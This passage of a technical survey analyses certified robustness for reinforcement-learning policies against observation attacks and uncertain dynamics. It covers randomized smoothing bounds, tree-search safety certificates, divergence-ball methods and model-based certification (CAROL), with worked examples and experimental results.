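2. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the most fragile event. Among all events with clean probability p, the attack reduces one the most. It consists of the episode histories for which the ratio of attacked to clean probability density is lowest.
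3. The timing of the errors does not matter for this event. Once everything before a late step is fixed, the attack only moves the centre of a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. The harm depends on the size of the move and not on its direction or on how the adversary divides it between steps. The last two errors can therefore be merged into one at the earlier step. Repeating this puts the whole budget into the first number of the first observation.
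4. Two ordinary bell curves remain, a distance B apart. The most fragile event is that the first noisy number falls below some cut-off, and its probability drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The theorem shows that no attack on any policy, at any time, does more harm than a first-step attack does in the worst possible combination of policy and environment. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination with a single-step game in which the policy earns the reward if the first noisy number is below a cut-off. The bound holds with equality there, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the policy or the environment. The first-step attack is part of the proof and need not be a good attack on any real policy. For example, corrupting the first frame of a Pong game may have no effect.

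Applying the theorem at every return level and integrating the resulting probabilities bounds the expected return. The robot's return is either 10 or 0, so one level is enough, and with B = 10 cm the certified return is 9.9 instead of CROP's 2.0. A short derivation also shows that the theorem strengthens CROP. The expected return falls by at most L/2 per unit of total error, and both this bound and the percentile bound hold even if the adversary adapts.

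In practice p has to be estimated from sampled episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and certified at 95% confidence. Even if every episode succeeded, they could conclude only that p is at least 99.97%. With B = 4σ, this limits the certified probability to at most 28%, however good the policy is.

The experiments covered four tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balanced a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, using measurements of position and speed. In Mountain Car, it had 999 steps to drive a weak car up a hill and chose its acceleration from a continuous range. Pong and Freeway used images of 84 × 84 pixels. Pong ended after one goal, typically about 100 steps, and Freeway after 250 steps. The agents often used several recent frames at once, and the adversary could corrupt each frame only when it first appeared.

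Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary agents without smoothing, using the attack budget on steps where the agent's own value estimates indicated that a wrong action would do the most harm. In Cartpole and one-goal Pong, these agents did worse under this one attack than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to do under any attack. The smoothed agents also did considerably better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. It is unclear whether the certificates are loose or the attack was weak, since smoothed agents are harder to attack.

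The method failed on a full game of Pong, played until one player scores 21 goals, where the smoothed agent's guarantee was no better than the undefended agent's measured performance under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that their bound covers a worst case in which one error affects all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong has little effect on the next. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average result grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow.

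Finite sampling weakens the certificates further. The certificates for full Pong use a confidence margin that covers all return levels at once, about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 episodes. A budget of σ for one round corresponds to about 4.6σ for 21 rounds. With that margin and a budget of 4.6σ, even a perfect agent's certified probability of reaching any return level above the minimum would be below 1%.

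### Following every branch

CROP also includes a certificate that bounds the return in every single episode from a given starting state. For this one, the policy averages its value estimates over many noise samples before it acts, so that each observation leads to one definite action. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No error smaller than

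r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is 0.26σ. Similar formulas give the error at which the third-best action becomes possible, and so on.

The search starts with ε = 0 and a single trajectory. It raises ε to the next value at which some step gains a new possible action, runs the environment along the new branch, and repeats. The lowest return on any branch is the certified return for that ε. The method requires deterministic dynamics because the search runs each branch only once, so if an action could lead to several next states, it could miss the worst of them.

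The loading robot illustrates this if it rounds its commands to the nearest 10 cm, with halves rounded up. With camera errors of up to 0.2 m and no smoothing, it can command 40, 50 or 60 cm at the first step. Each of these can be followed by three different commands at the second step, which makes nine branches. On a good floor, all nine end between 10 and 40 cm from the edge, so the certified return is 10.

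Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies from nine training methods. For many policies, a real attack lowered the return to the certified value over a wide range of ε, which shows that the search was exact there. Some policies with equal returns under attack had very different certificates, so attacks alone would not have distinguished them. The search certified Freeway policies for much larger errors than Pong policies. For Pong, it gave useful bounds only when the smoothing noise and the errors were both small.

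Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) adapted the tree search to safety in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*. They look for the largest per-step error ε at which the system cannot reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps. In their policy, one network estimates the positions of other cars from an image, and another chooses an action based on these estimates.

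At each node of the tree, the method computes a box that contains every position estimate the adversary could cause, then bounds each action's value above and below over that box. An action remains possible unless another action is certain to have a higher value. The method simulates every possible action and stops as soon as one branch reaches an unsafe state. The certificate is the last ε for which the whole tree was safe.

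If the list of possible actions at each node includes every action the adversary can cause, the tree contains every state the adversary can reach. Listing extra actions can make the certified ε too small but never too large. If the lists are exact, the certified ε is off by at most one step in the grid of ε values that the method tries.

The experiments used three simulated driving scenarios, and "unsafe" meant a collision or coming within one unit of distance of another vehicle. The tree could in principle grow exponentially, but few actions were possible at most nodes. The search visited less than 5% of the full tree for 5 steps and less than 0.001% for 15 steps. Ordinary training produced policies with no meaningful certificate, so the result depended on training against adversarial errors. The certificate also applies only to the tree's starting state, and 15 steps cover only a short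 drive.

### From thresholds to a ball of distributions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected return without treating each return level separately. Here p now stands for the probability distribution of whole clean episodes, q for the distribution under an attack, and the divergence D(q‖p) for a measure of how far q is from p. If every attack within the budget keeps D(q‖p) below some radius, all attacked distributions lie inside a "ball" around p. The lowest expected return over the ball is a valid certificate, although the ball also contains distributions that no attack can produce.

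Searching over all distributions in the ball looks impossible, but the problem is convex and has an equivalent form, its dual, with only two unknown numbers:

max over ν > 0 and η of ν × { η − E[ f*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ] }.

Here J is the return of a clean episode, ε_D is the radius of the ball, and f* is a function that depends on the chosen divergence. The expectation is over clean episodes only, so there is no need to simulate an attack. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to choose ν and η and another 10,000 to compute the bound at 99% confidence. A poor choice of ν and η makes the bound lower but still valid, because every choice gives a value below the true minimum.

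The certified return depends a good deal on the choice of divergence. Total variation distance gives a ball of radius 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, which is 0.38 when B = σ. For the loading robot, this certifies a return of 6.2, since up to 38% of the probability can move from success to failure. The hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of q(A) − λp(A) over all events A, for a chosen λ ≥ 1. With the best λ, it certifies 9.9, the same as Kumar and colleagues' theorem.

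Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as the threshold bound. In their experiments it was tighter for larger budgets, especially in Freeway, and in Cartpole it took 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039. But a small extension of the one-step game shows that no valid certificate based only on clean returns can be higher than the threshold bound with all return levels and unlimited samples. If the return in that game falls as the first noisy number rises, in a way that gives the clean returns exactly the measured distribution, then an attack of size B lowers the probability of reaching each return level to its threshold bound, for all levels at once. The measured gains must therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of thresholds and episodes.

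The ball's more lasting advantage is that it can be adapted to other kinds of attack. Mu and colleagues also certify against an adversary who must keep the sum of the absolute errors within a limit, and against one who can change a limited number of the agent's actions. In the second case, the policy randomizes its actions instead of its observations.

### Training for a better certificate

All these methods certify a policy after training, but training only with added noise may not produce the policy that is easiest to certify. CAMP (Wang et al., 2025) therefore changes the training. Ideally, training would maximize the certified radius, which is the largest budget B at which the certified return stays above a target. However, that radius is computed by a numerical search over sampled episodes, so it provides no gradient for training.

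CAMP instead widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions at each step, which makes it harder for an observation error to change the action. When Wang and colleagues added this goal to ordinary value learning, the network overestimated its values. They solved this by training a reference network to learn the values in the usual way and a main network to imitate its choice of actions while widening the gap.

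The procedure of Kumar and colleagues certifies the policy trained with CAMP, using 10,000 episodes. The arguments that motivate the training are partly heuristic, but the certificate does not depend on them. In one version of Cartpole, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were also large in a driving simulator, but smaller in three Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks. For one-goal Pong, it took 28 GPU-hours instead of 13.

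The certificate for the whole return improved even though some steps remained vulnerable. In Cartpole, the smallest value gap over 10,000 games was 0 for policies trained in the ordinary way and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. A tiny error at such a step could still change the action, but a few vulnerable steps need not decide the return of an episode.

### Risk-averse returns and the first-step assumption

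In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang extended the divergence ball to exponential utility. When its negative parameter β is close to 0, this utility is roughly the expected return minus |β|/2 times the variance of the return. Only the quantity inside the expectation changes, so the dual has the same form as in ReCePS. They prove that the dual's solution is a lower bound on the utility under every attack in the ball.

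The threshold method can also bound this utility, although neither paper does so. It bounds the probability of reaching each return level, so it can bound any quantity that rises with the return. Suppose the return is 1 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, and take β = −1 and B = σ. The clean utility is 0.84, and the threshold method certifies 0.49, compared with 0.40 for a total variation ball.

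In their experiments, risk-averse training generally led to better certificates, even for the ordinary expected return, but more risk aversion did not always help. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the certificates improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and became worse at −0.8. They explain the pattern with the example of a machine that wears out, where maintenance costs 2 and repair after a breakdown costs 5. Risk-averse policies maintain the machine earlier, so a wrong reading is less likely to change the decision, but overly cautious policies waste money on maintenance.

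To find the radius of the ball, Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the adversary corrupts only the first observation. Their reason is that an early error affects everything that follows. This is not enough to justify the assumption, because a later error can do more harm, as in Pong when the ball is close to the paddle. Mu and colleagues make the same assumption to simplify the analysis.

For the two kinds of budget that they work out, however, a proof can replace the assumption. Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits how much any attack, early or late, can change the probability of any event in the episode. Total variation and hockey-stick divergence depend only on such changes, so no attack with a total of B, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, produces a larger divergence than a first-step attack of size B. The same is true for a budget on the sum of absolute errors, since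 that sum is never smaller than the square-root measure.

The assumption fails for other budgets that their framework is meant to include. They define the total error as (Σ|δ|ᵏ)^(1/k) for any finite k of at least 1, summing over all observed numbers and steps. With k = 4, a budget of ε and one observed number per step, an adversary restricted to the first step can make an error of ε. One who spreads the budget over 100 steps can make an error of 0.32ε at each, or 3.2ε in the square-root measure. If the return depends on all the observations, a certificate that covers only first-step attacks can be too high. Their experiments use only k = 1 and k = 2, so this problem does not affect them.

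### Where the proofs rely on fixed dynamics

Fixed dynamics can be random, except in the tree searches. For example, the Atari games in Kumar and colleagues' tests randomly altered some of the agent's actions. Without this randomness, an agent could have memorized a winning sequence and ignored the screen. No observation error would affect such an agent, but it would depend completely on the game behaving as before.

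The proofs require the transition probabilities to be the same in the clean episodes and under attack. Each method relies on this assumption at a specific point.

| Method | Where fixed dynamics enter |
|---|---|
| CROP, smoothed return | The clean returns come from sampled episodes in one environment |
| CROP, tree search | Each branch comes from running one deterministic environment |
| Kumar and colleagues | Transition probabilities cancel in the proof, and p comes from sampled episodes |
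| Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik | A simulator, assumed correct, gives the next state for any state and action |
| Mu and colleagues | The clean distribution at the centre of the ball has the same transition probabilities as the attacked one |
| Wang and colleagues | The same two places as in Kumar and colleagues |
| Li, Panda and Xiang | The same transition probabilities cancel in the divergence, and the returns come from sampled episodes |

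Smoothing works for a wide range of environments because the terms that describe the environment cancel. The probability density of an episode is a product of transition probabilities, action probabilities and noise densities. In the ratio of attacked to clean density, the first two cancel and only the noise densities remain. The theorem therefore holds even for environments with no known mathematical model, including non-Markov ones. But if the environment changes from P to P′ after testing, a factor P′/P remains at every step, and the noise does not limit it. Extending the bound to changed dynamics would require a separate limit on that factor.

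The same difficulty is easier to see with a simulator. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik note that many verification methods require the equations of motion, and that being able to simulate any transition is a weaker requirement. It is still a strong requirement, because a wrong simulator gives wrong branches. For the robot with rounded commands, all nine branches are safe in a simulator that assumes good grip. But if the robot slides 1.5 times as far as commanded, a first command of 60 cm takes it to 10 cm from the edge, and it then goes over even if the second reading is accurate.

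Smoothing can also make a policy more vulnerable to changed dynamics. At the same grip of 1.5, the original half-distance robot stops 6 cm from the edge when its camera is accurate and no noise is added. With smoothing noise of 10 cm, it falls off in about 21% of episodes even without an attack on the camera. A total camera error of 10 cm can raise the failure rate to about 58%. On a good floor, 10,000 successful test episodes would have certified that the same robot succeeds at least 99% of the time under any such error.

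## Can a smoothing certificate be extended to uncertain dynamics?

A smoothing certificate can cover uncertain dynamics in two ways. One is to apply the existing theorem to each allowed environment, which requires a lower bound on the policy's success rate in every one. The other is to bound how far the dynamics can differ from those in the tests. Literature searches found no published version of either extension, so both are derived here from published results, and the joint bounds below are calculations.

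### Applying the theorem to each environment

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues holds for any environment that stays the same between the clean episodes and the attack. Suppose that in every allowed environment, the smoothed policy reaches some return threshold with probability at least p_min when nobody attacks its observations. Whichever environment occurs, the theorem then applies with a clean probability of p_min or more. Its bound rises with the clean probability, so for every allowed environment and every attack with a total of at most B,

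P(return reaches the threshold) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min) − B/σ).

When B = σ and the policy succeeds in 95% of clean episodes in its test environment, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 74% under attack in that environment. If the clean success rate falls to 80% in the worst allowed environment, the joint guarantee is 44%. When the return can take many values, the same step works at each return level, but each level needs its own p_min.

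The loading robot shows that this bound can be exact. With smoothing noise of 10 cm, it does worst on the most slippery floor (g = 1.5), where it succeeds in 79% of clean episodes. A total camera error of 10 cm can lower this to 42%, which is the rate the formula guarantees, so no better guarantee is possible.

The theorem also covers non-Markov environments, so a disturbance that reacts to events counts as one fixed environment if it follows a fixed rule. An example is a gust of wind that comes whenever a drone is near an obstacle. The joint bound covers all such disturbances only if p_min holds under every rule they could follow. A success rate measured in unchanging environments may be much too high to use as p_min, as Grand-Clément's two-state example showed.

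These rules must include ones that respond to the smoothing noise already drawn, because the observation adversary can see that noise and a disturbance coordinated with the adversary can depend on it too. Responding to past noise makes no difference if the policy acts only on its latest noisy observation, because past noise then affects the future only through the actions taken. It can matter if the policy reuses earlier frames, because the same noise then influences several actions. For the loading robot, p_min remains 79% even if the disturbance responds to the noise, because the most slippery floor is the worst one at both steps.

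### Finding the worst success rate

The difficulty is now finding p_min. For a finite model with rectangular uncertainty, exact robust evaluation gives it directly. The smoothing theorem then covers a budget, measured in metres, for the whole episode. The joint recursion can only approximate such a budget.

If the worst environment is known, as with the robot's grip, sampling episodes in that environment is enough. For example, 7,900 successes in 10,000 episodes give a lower bound of 78.3% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. Using this bound lowers the joint guarantee from 42% to 41%.

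If the worst environment is unknown, one can test many. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *CORE-RL* for policies whose internals the tester cannot inspect. They ran 10,000 episodes in each setting, combining observation noise, action noise and changes to the dynamics in various ways. In one simulated car task, they scaled mass and friction by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 and delayed actions by up to five steps. They computed an upper limit on the failure rate in each setting from the number of failures, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of episodes. They also adjusted for the number of settings, so that all the limits hold together with 90% confidence.

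The tests show why both kinds of error need to be included at once. In a navigation task, the safest of four policies failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 3.0% with action noise scaled to 10% of each variable's range. When GS and colleagues added observation noise of the same relative size, the policy failed in 68%. Their results are also a reason to certify a success rate rather than an average. With a small amount of action noise, that policy's average reward was 21.7, but the guaranteed average was −278 because the calculation allowed for a very wide range of possible rewards.

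A Clopper–Pearson limit could serve as the clean probability in the smoothing theorem. The number of tested environments has little statistical effect. If the loading robot's tester tried 1,000 grips instead of one and the lowest observed success rate was still 79%, the joint guarantee would be 40%. The main problem is that the success rate may be lower at an untested combination of mass and friction. Running more episodes at other settings can't rule this out without a limit on how quickly the rate can change as the settings vary.

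A fitted curve does not close these gaps either. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) fits a polynomial to a policy model's performance at sampled parameter values. Its guarantee allows large errors on a small fraction of the parameter space, and the worst environment could lie in that fraction.

### Certificates from sampled environments

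If environments are drawn at random, one can guarantee performance in most of them rather than in the worst case. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) does this without assuming that the parameters, their distribution or the resulting transition probabilities are known. Its main example is a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The wind differs each day, so each day is a new environment.

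They first train a policy on one group of sampled environments. The certificate then comes from a second group, in three steps:

1. In each environment, they record up to a million trajectories and count how often each action leads to each next state. The counts give an interval for every transition probability. Together, the intervals contain the true environment with probability at least 99.99%.
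2. They calculate the policy's worst performance over all transition probabilities within the intervals. This gives a lower bound on its performance in that environment.
3. They take the lowest of these bounds as the performance guarantee. A result from scenario optimization, a theory of decisions based on random samples, then limits the chance that a new environment is worse than every sampled one.

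The third step is easiest to understand when the sampled environments are known exactly. If more than 1.5% of all environments were worse than a given level, the chance that 300 random draws would miss all of them would be at most about 1%, since 0.985³⁰⁰ is about 0.01. So if the guarantee is the lowest performance among 300 samples, the risk that a new environment falls below it is at most about 1.5%, with 99% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues extended this argument to environments known only through intervals. Requiring all 300 sets of intervals to be correct would lower the confidence too much, so their theorem allows a few to be wrong and gives a slightly higher bound on the risk.

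For the drone, with 300 verification environments, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target was 0.71. The lowest true probability among the sampled environments was 0.711. With 99% confidence, the risk that a new environment would have a lower probability than guaranteed was at most 2.7%. Of 1,000 new environments, 0.3% did. Ignoring the ten worst samples gives a higher guarantee but raises the limit on this risk to 7.5%.

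These certificates assume correct observations, but they can be combined with smoothing. Suppose a smoothed drone policy had the same figures. In all but 2.7% of environments, its clean success rate would be at least 71%, so its success rate under an attack with B = σ would be at least 33%. Averaged over all new environments, including the 2.7%, its success rate under this attack would be at least 32%. The interval method needs a finite list of states, but Schnitzer and colleagues note that any method that gives a lower bound on performance with a known confidence can replace it. For a neural policy that acts on images over a finite horizon, counting successes in each sampled environment would give such a bound.

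Working directly from episodes may also give tighter results. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and compares its certificates with the interval method in a grid world. The interval bounds became much looser in a larger grid because the method divides its allowed error among more transitions. The bounds from episodes stayed about as close to the measured success rate in the larger grid as in the smaller one.

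This kind of guarantee is weaker than a worst-case guarantee for three reasons. The policy may fail completely in the 2.7% of environments that the certificate leaves out. The new environment must come from the same distribution as the samples, so tests on summer days give no guarantee for winter storms. Finally, each sampled environment has fixed transition probabilities, so the certificate does not cover a wind that changes in response to the drone.

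Other work addresses the first two of these weaknesses, under more restrictive conditions. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) allows the distribution of environments to shift between training and deployment by a bounded Wasserstein distance. For linear time-invariant systems, the resulting calculation is tractable. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* studies a single unknown environment and converts observed transition frequencies into a set that contains the true parameter values with a chosen confidence. Simplified versions of this set always enclose it. The lowest clean success rate over such a set would be a valid p_min for that environment, with the same confidence. This works only for finite models with known formulas linking parameters to transition probabilities.

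### Limiting the change in dynamics

The second extension uses clean episodes from one test environment with transition probabilities P. Let p be the probability distribution over whole clean episodes in this environment, and q the distribution when an adversary corrupts the observations and the true transition probabilities are P′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over episodes drawn from q. It is 0 if p and q are the same.

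By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between whole episodes is the sum of the average divergences added at each step, given everything that came before. At each step there are three possible sources:

- The policy adds nothing, because it reacts to a given noisy observation in the same way in both cases.
- An observation error of size e moves the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which adds e²/(2σ²). The squared errors sum to at most B², so they add at most B²/(2σ²) over the episode.
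- The change from P to P′ adds the divergence between the two distributions of the next state. If this is at most κ in every situation, T steps add at most Tκ.

Therefore KL(q‖p) ≤ Tκ + B²/(2σ²). By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between q and p by at most √(KL/2). The expected return can therefore fall by at most √(KL/2) times the range between the lowest and highest possible returns.

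Each part of this argument has precedents. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) uses the chain rule for two Markov chains. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) uses the divergence per step to bound the difference in return between two environments. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining them. It limits the KL divergence of both process noise and measurement noise at every step, and proves that the best policy for the worst case is still linear. This result is for linear systems with quadratic costs.

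The table shows the bound for 100 steps and B = 0.5σ. The last column is for a policy that succeeds in 95% of clean episodes.

| κ | Total divergence | Largest loss of expected return, as a share of its range | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 25% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 0.225 | 34% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1.125 | 75% | 41% |

Each success rate is the lowest in a ball of distributions like the one Mu and colleagues use. The ball's radius is the total divergence from both kinds of error. This calculation is tighter than Pinsker's inequality, so the success rates are higher than 95% minus the loss.

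There is a simple formula for the expected return over this ball. For any negative β,

expected return under q ≥ U_β − (Tκ + B²/(2σ²))/|β|,

where U_β is the exponential utility of the clean returns. This is the risk-averse measure that Li and colleagues certify, and they note that economists also interpret it as a criterion for decisions under model uncertainty. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, β = −1.85 gives a utility of 0.87 for the policy in the table. Subtracting 0.12 for κ = 0.001 leaves 0.75.

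The values of κ in the table allow only small errors. If a vehicle's movements have Gaussian noise with standard deviation w, a constant error of d per step gives κ = d²/(2w²). With w = 1 cm, κ = 0.001 allows an error of 0.45 mm per step and κ = 0.01 allows 1.4 mm. For the vehicle beside the ditch, a drift probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 gives κ = 0.154, which makes Pinsker's bound useless after 13 steps even if all observations are correct.

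The bound can still help with the gaps between tested environments. If every allowed environment is within κ = 0.001 of a tested one, and the policy succeeds in at least 95% of clean episodes in each tested environment, the 75% guarantee holds for every allowed environment.

### Errors that last

Kumar and colleagues could replace any observation attack with a single error at the first step because the attack has a fixed total budget. A dynamics error such as poor grip recurs at every step with no such budget, and its effect grows with the length of the episode.

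Counting κ only once, as if the error occurred only at the first step, would give a wrong certificate. For κ = 0.01 in the table, the largest loss would appear to be 26% instead of 75%. Suppose success depends on the sum of 100 movements, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation w and a constant error of 0.14w. The errors shift the sum by 14w, but its standard deviation is only 10w, so the success rate can fall from 76% to 24% without any attack on the observations.

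The proof by Kumar and colleagues also works only if each error just shifts the mean of a Gaussian. A change from P to P′ can alter the next-state distribution in any way, so the worst-case event may no longer be a threshold on one noisy variable.

The proof does work if the dynamics have Gaussian noise with standard deviation w in every direction and the error only moves its centre, by at most d per step. One can then treat the noise in the dynamics as additional smoothing noise. The errors in the dynamics count as a single shift of d√T, and the success rate under both kinds of error is at least

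Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(B²/σ² + Td²/w²)),

where p is the clean success rate. For the three rows of the table, this gives 87%, 83% and 56%. The shift may depend on the state and the command, so it can represent a weak motor or poor grip, as long as it never exceeds d.

### States that the tests could never reach

The KL bound fails if the true dynamics can reach a state that has probability zero under P, because the ratio q/p is then infinite for some episodes, which makes the divergence infinite. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar chain rule to language models that interact with an environment, but it explicitly rules this case out and also assumes shared dynamics.

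The loading robot's movements have no random error, so even a grip of 1.001 instead of 1 takes it to positions that are impossible in the test environment. The KL bound then gives no guarantee. The first extension still guarantees success in 42% of episodes for grips up to 1.5, because it compares success rates and does not require the same states to be possible in every environment.

If the new states are rare, total variation distance still gives a useful bound. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) proves that the distance between two joint distributions is at most the distance between their first parts plus the average distance between their second parts. Suppose a wheel can break with probability 0.1% at each step but never breaks in the test environment. Over 100 steps, the difference adds at most 10 percentage points to the distance. An observation attack with B = 0.5σ adds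 at most 20 more, so the expected return can fall by no more than 30% of its range.

Random error in the robot's movements would also keep the KL divergence finite. A grip of 1.05 would make the robot slide an extra 2.5 cm on a command of 0.5 m. If each move had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, that slide would add 0.125 to the divergence, as much as the observation attack in the table. A grip of 1.5 would add 12.5 on the same move, but Pinsker's bound is useless once the divergence reaches 2.

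## Can a return be certified through a learned model of the environment?

One calculation through a learned model can bound the return while accounting for both observation errors and model errors. The main method of this kind is CAROL, by Yang and colleagues. Its bound applies to the real environment only if the model's errors stay within an assumed limit, which is estimated from data in the experiments.

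Smoothing certificates need only sampled episodes, but CAROL needs a description of the environment that it can analyse mathematically. It therefore trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward, then analyses the policy and this network together.

### Running a policy on boxes of states

CAROL uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Each set is a box, which gives every variable an interval. The vectors c and w hold the centres and half-widths of these intervals. If a network layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, the new centre is Mc and the new half-width is |M|w, where |M| contains the absolute values of M's entries. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, CAROL applies the function to both ends of each interval.

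Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, y lies between 1 and 3, and a unit computes ReLU(x − 2y + 3). Before the ReLU, the interval has centre 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and half-width 1 + 2 = 3, so it runs from −3 to 3. After the ReLU, it runs from 0 to 3. A box computed this way contains every possible output, but it may also contain values that no input produces.

To bound a return, CAROL starts from a sampled initial state and repeats five steps until it reaches the horizon:

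1. It widens the box of possible states to include every allowed observation.
2. It passes this wider box through the policy, which gives a box of possible actions.
3. It passes the original state box and the action box through the learned model, which gives a box of next states and an interval of rewards.
4. It widens both results by the model error bound ε.
5. It adds the lowest reward in the interval to the running total.

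Step 3 uses the original state box because a false observation does not change the true state.

To handle random dynamics, CAROL draws the noise for a whole episode, computes the worst total reward for that noise, and averages these totals over N episodes. For each draw, the boxes contain every trajectory that the allowed errors could cause, so the bound covers an adversary who reacts to everything that has happened so far, and even one who knows the future noise. The noise must have the same distribution in every state and after every action, which excludes, for example, a vehicle that skids more unpredictably at high speed.

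### The two-step example with a model error

The table shows the two-step example from Yang and colleagues, which starts in state 1. Each action equals the observed state, and the reward and next state both equal the state plus the action. The table omits the noise because its average is zero. The last column, which is not in the published example, lets the true second state differ from the prediction by up to 0.1.

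| Quantity | No errors | Observation error up to 0.5 | Also a state error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Second action | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| Return | 6 | 4 to 8 | 3.8 to 8.2 |

The state error of 0.1 can lower the return by 0.2 because the second state affects the second reward both directly and through the action. The bound of 3.8 is exact, since observation errors of −0.5 at both steps and a state error of −0.1 produce that return. CAROL's model also predicts rewards, and the algorithm allows the same error in those predictions. If each reward can also be 0.1 lower than predicted, the bound falls to 3.6.

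The total loss here is the sum of the two losses, because the example is linear and the state error has the same size whatever the policy does. This was not the case in the loading platform and ditch examples.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let R be the expected return in the real environment under the worst observation adversary, and R̂ the average that CAROL computes from N episodes. Let δ_E be the probability that the model error exceeds ε at a given step. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

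R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)ᴴ] · C,

where Var is the variance of the computed worst-case return between episodes.

The first subtraction covers sampling error. With 25 episodes and 95% confidence, it is 0.89 standard deviations. In the two-step example with a perfect model, the standard deviation is 2, so the guaranteed return would be 2.2 instead of 4. With 10,000 episodes, it would be 3.9.

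The second subtracted term accounts for episodes in which the model error exceeds ε at some step. Its weight is the highest possible probability of such an error within H steps if the probability at each step is at most δ_E, regardless of what happened earlier.

| Horizon | Weight at δ_E = 0.1 | Weight at δ_E = 0.01 | Weight at δ_E = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 steps | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
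| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Yang and colleagues used δ_E = 0.1 in their experiments, so even over 10 steps most of C counts. The appendix gives

C = L_r(1 + L_π) · d · [(x^H + (1 − x)H − 1)/(1 − x)²], with x = L_E · L_π.

Here d is the largest model error in any state. The constants L_r, L_π and L_E limit how fast the reward, the policy's action and the model's prediction can change with their inputs. The term in square brackets adds up the effects of earlier errors on later states. If errors double at each step, so that x = 2, this term is 1,013 for 10 steps and more than a million for 20.

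The published formula for x seems to give too small a value. It includes the effect that an error in one state has on the next state through the action, but omits the direct effect. Suppose the next state is the old state plus the action, the policy always chooses the same action, and the model's prediction is off by d at every step. The predicted state is then off by 9d after nine steps, but the formula allows for an error of only d, since L_π is 0 for a constant policy. Replacing x by L_E(1 + L_π) repairs the proof but makes C larger.

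For deterministic environments with discrete states and actions, the appendix has a simpler version in which C is H times the range of rewards in a single step. With δ_E = 0.1, the certified return falls by 65% of C over 10 steps and by 88% of C over 20. To keep the loss below 10% of C over 20 steps, δ_E would have to be about 0.005 or less.

### Results on four simulated robots

The experiments used Hopper and three other robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. CAROL trained the policies with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the method from *When to Trust Your Model*, and added a penalty when the gap between the model's ordinary return and the box bound exceeded a chosen limit. During training it computed this gap only one step ahead. Each training step took about twice as long as in standard MBPO.

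For the final certificates, Yang and colleagues replaced plain boxes with CROWN, which is slower but bounds a network's output more tightly. They allowed observation errors of up to 1/255, or about 0.004, in each variable. The training limits were 13 to 19 times as large, at 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other two. Each result was an average over 25 starting states.

CAROL's policies had better certified returns than those from MBPO alone, but the certificates covered only short horizons. They became poor at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while an episode in these tasks can last 1,000 steps. This is partly because boxes widen with the horizon. Model error was not the main obstacle. When Yang and colleagues set it to zero, the certified returns rose and Walker2d's certificates stayed useful for longer, but the overall pattern hardly changed.

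The plotted certificates are R̂ divided by the number of steps. They allow for errors of up to ε but leave out both terms that the theorem subtracts, and the paper gives no values for C. They are therefore bounds for environments that stay within ε of the model at every step, not guaranteed returns for the MuJoCo tasks.

A policy trained together with a model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training five more models on data from random policies and certifying the finished policies in them. CAROL's certified returns were slightly lower in these models than in the one it was trained with, but still higher than those of two other robust training methods, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO.

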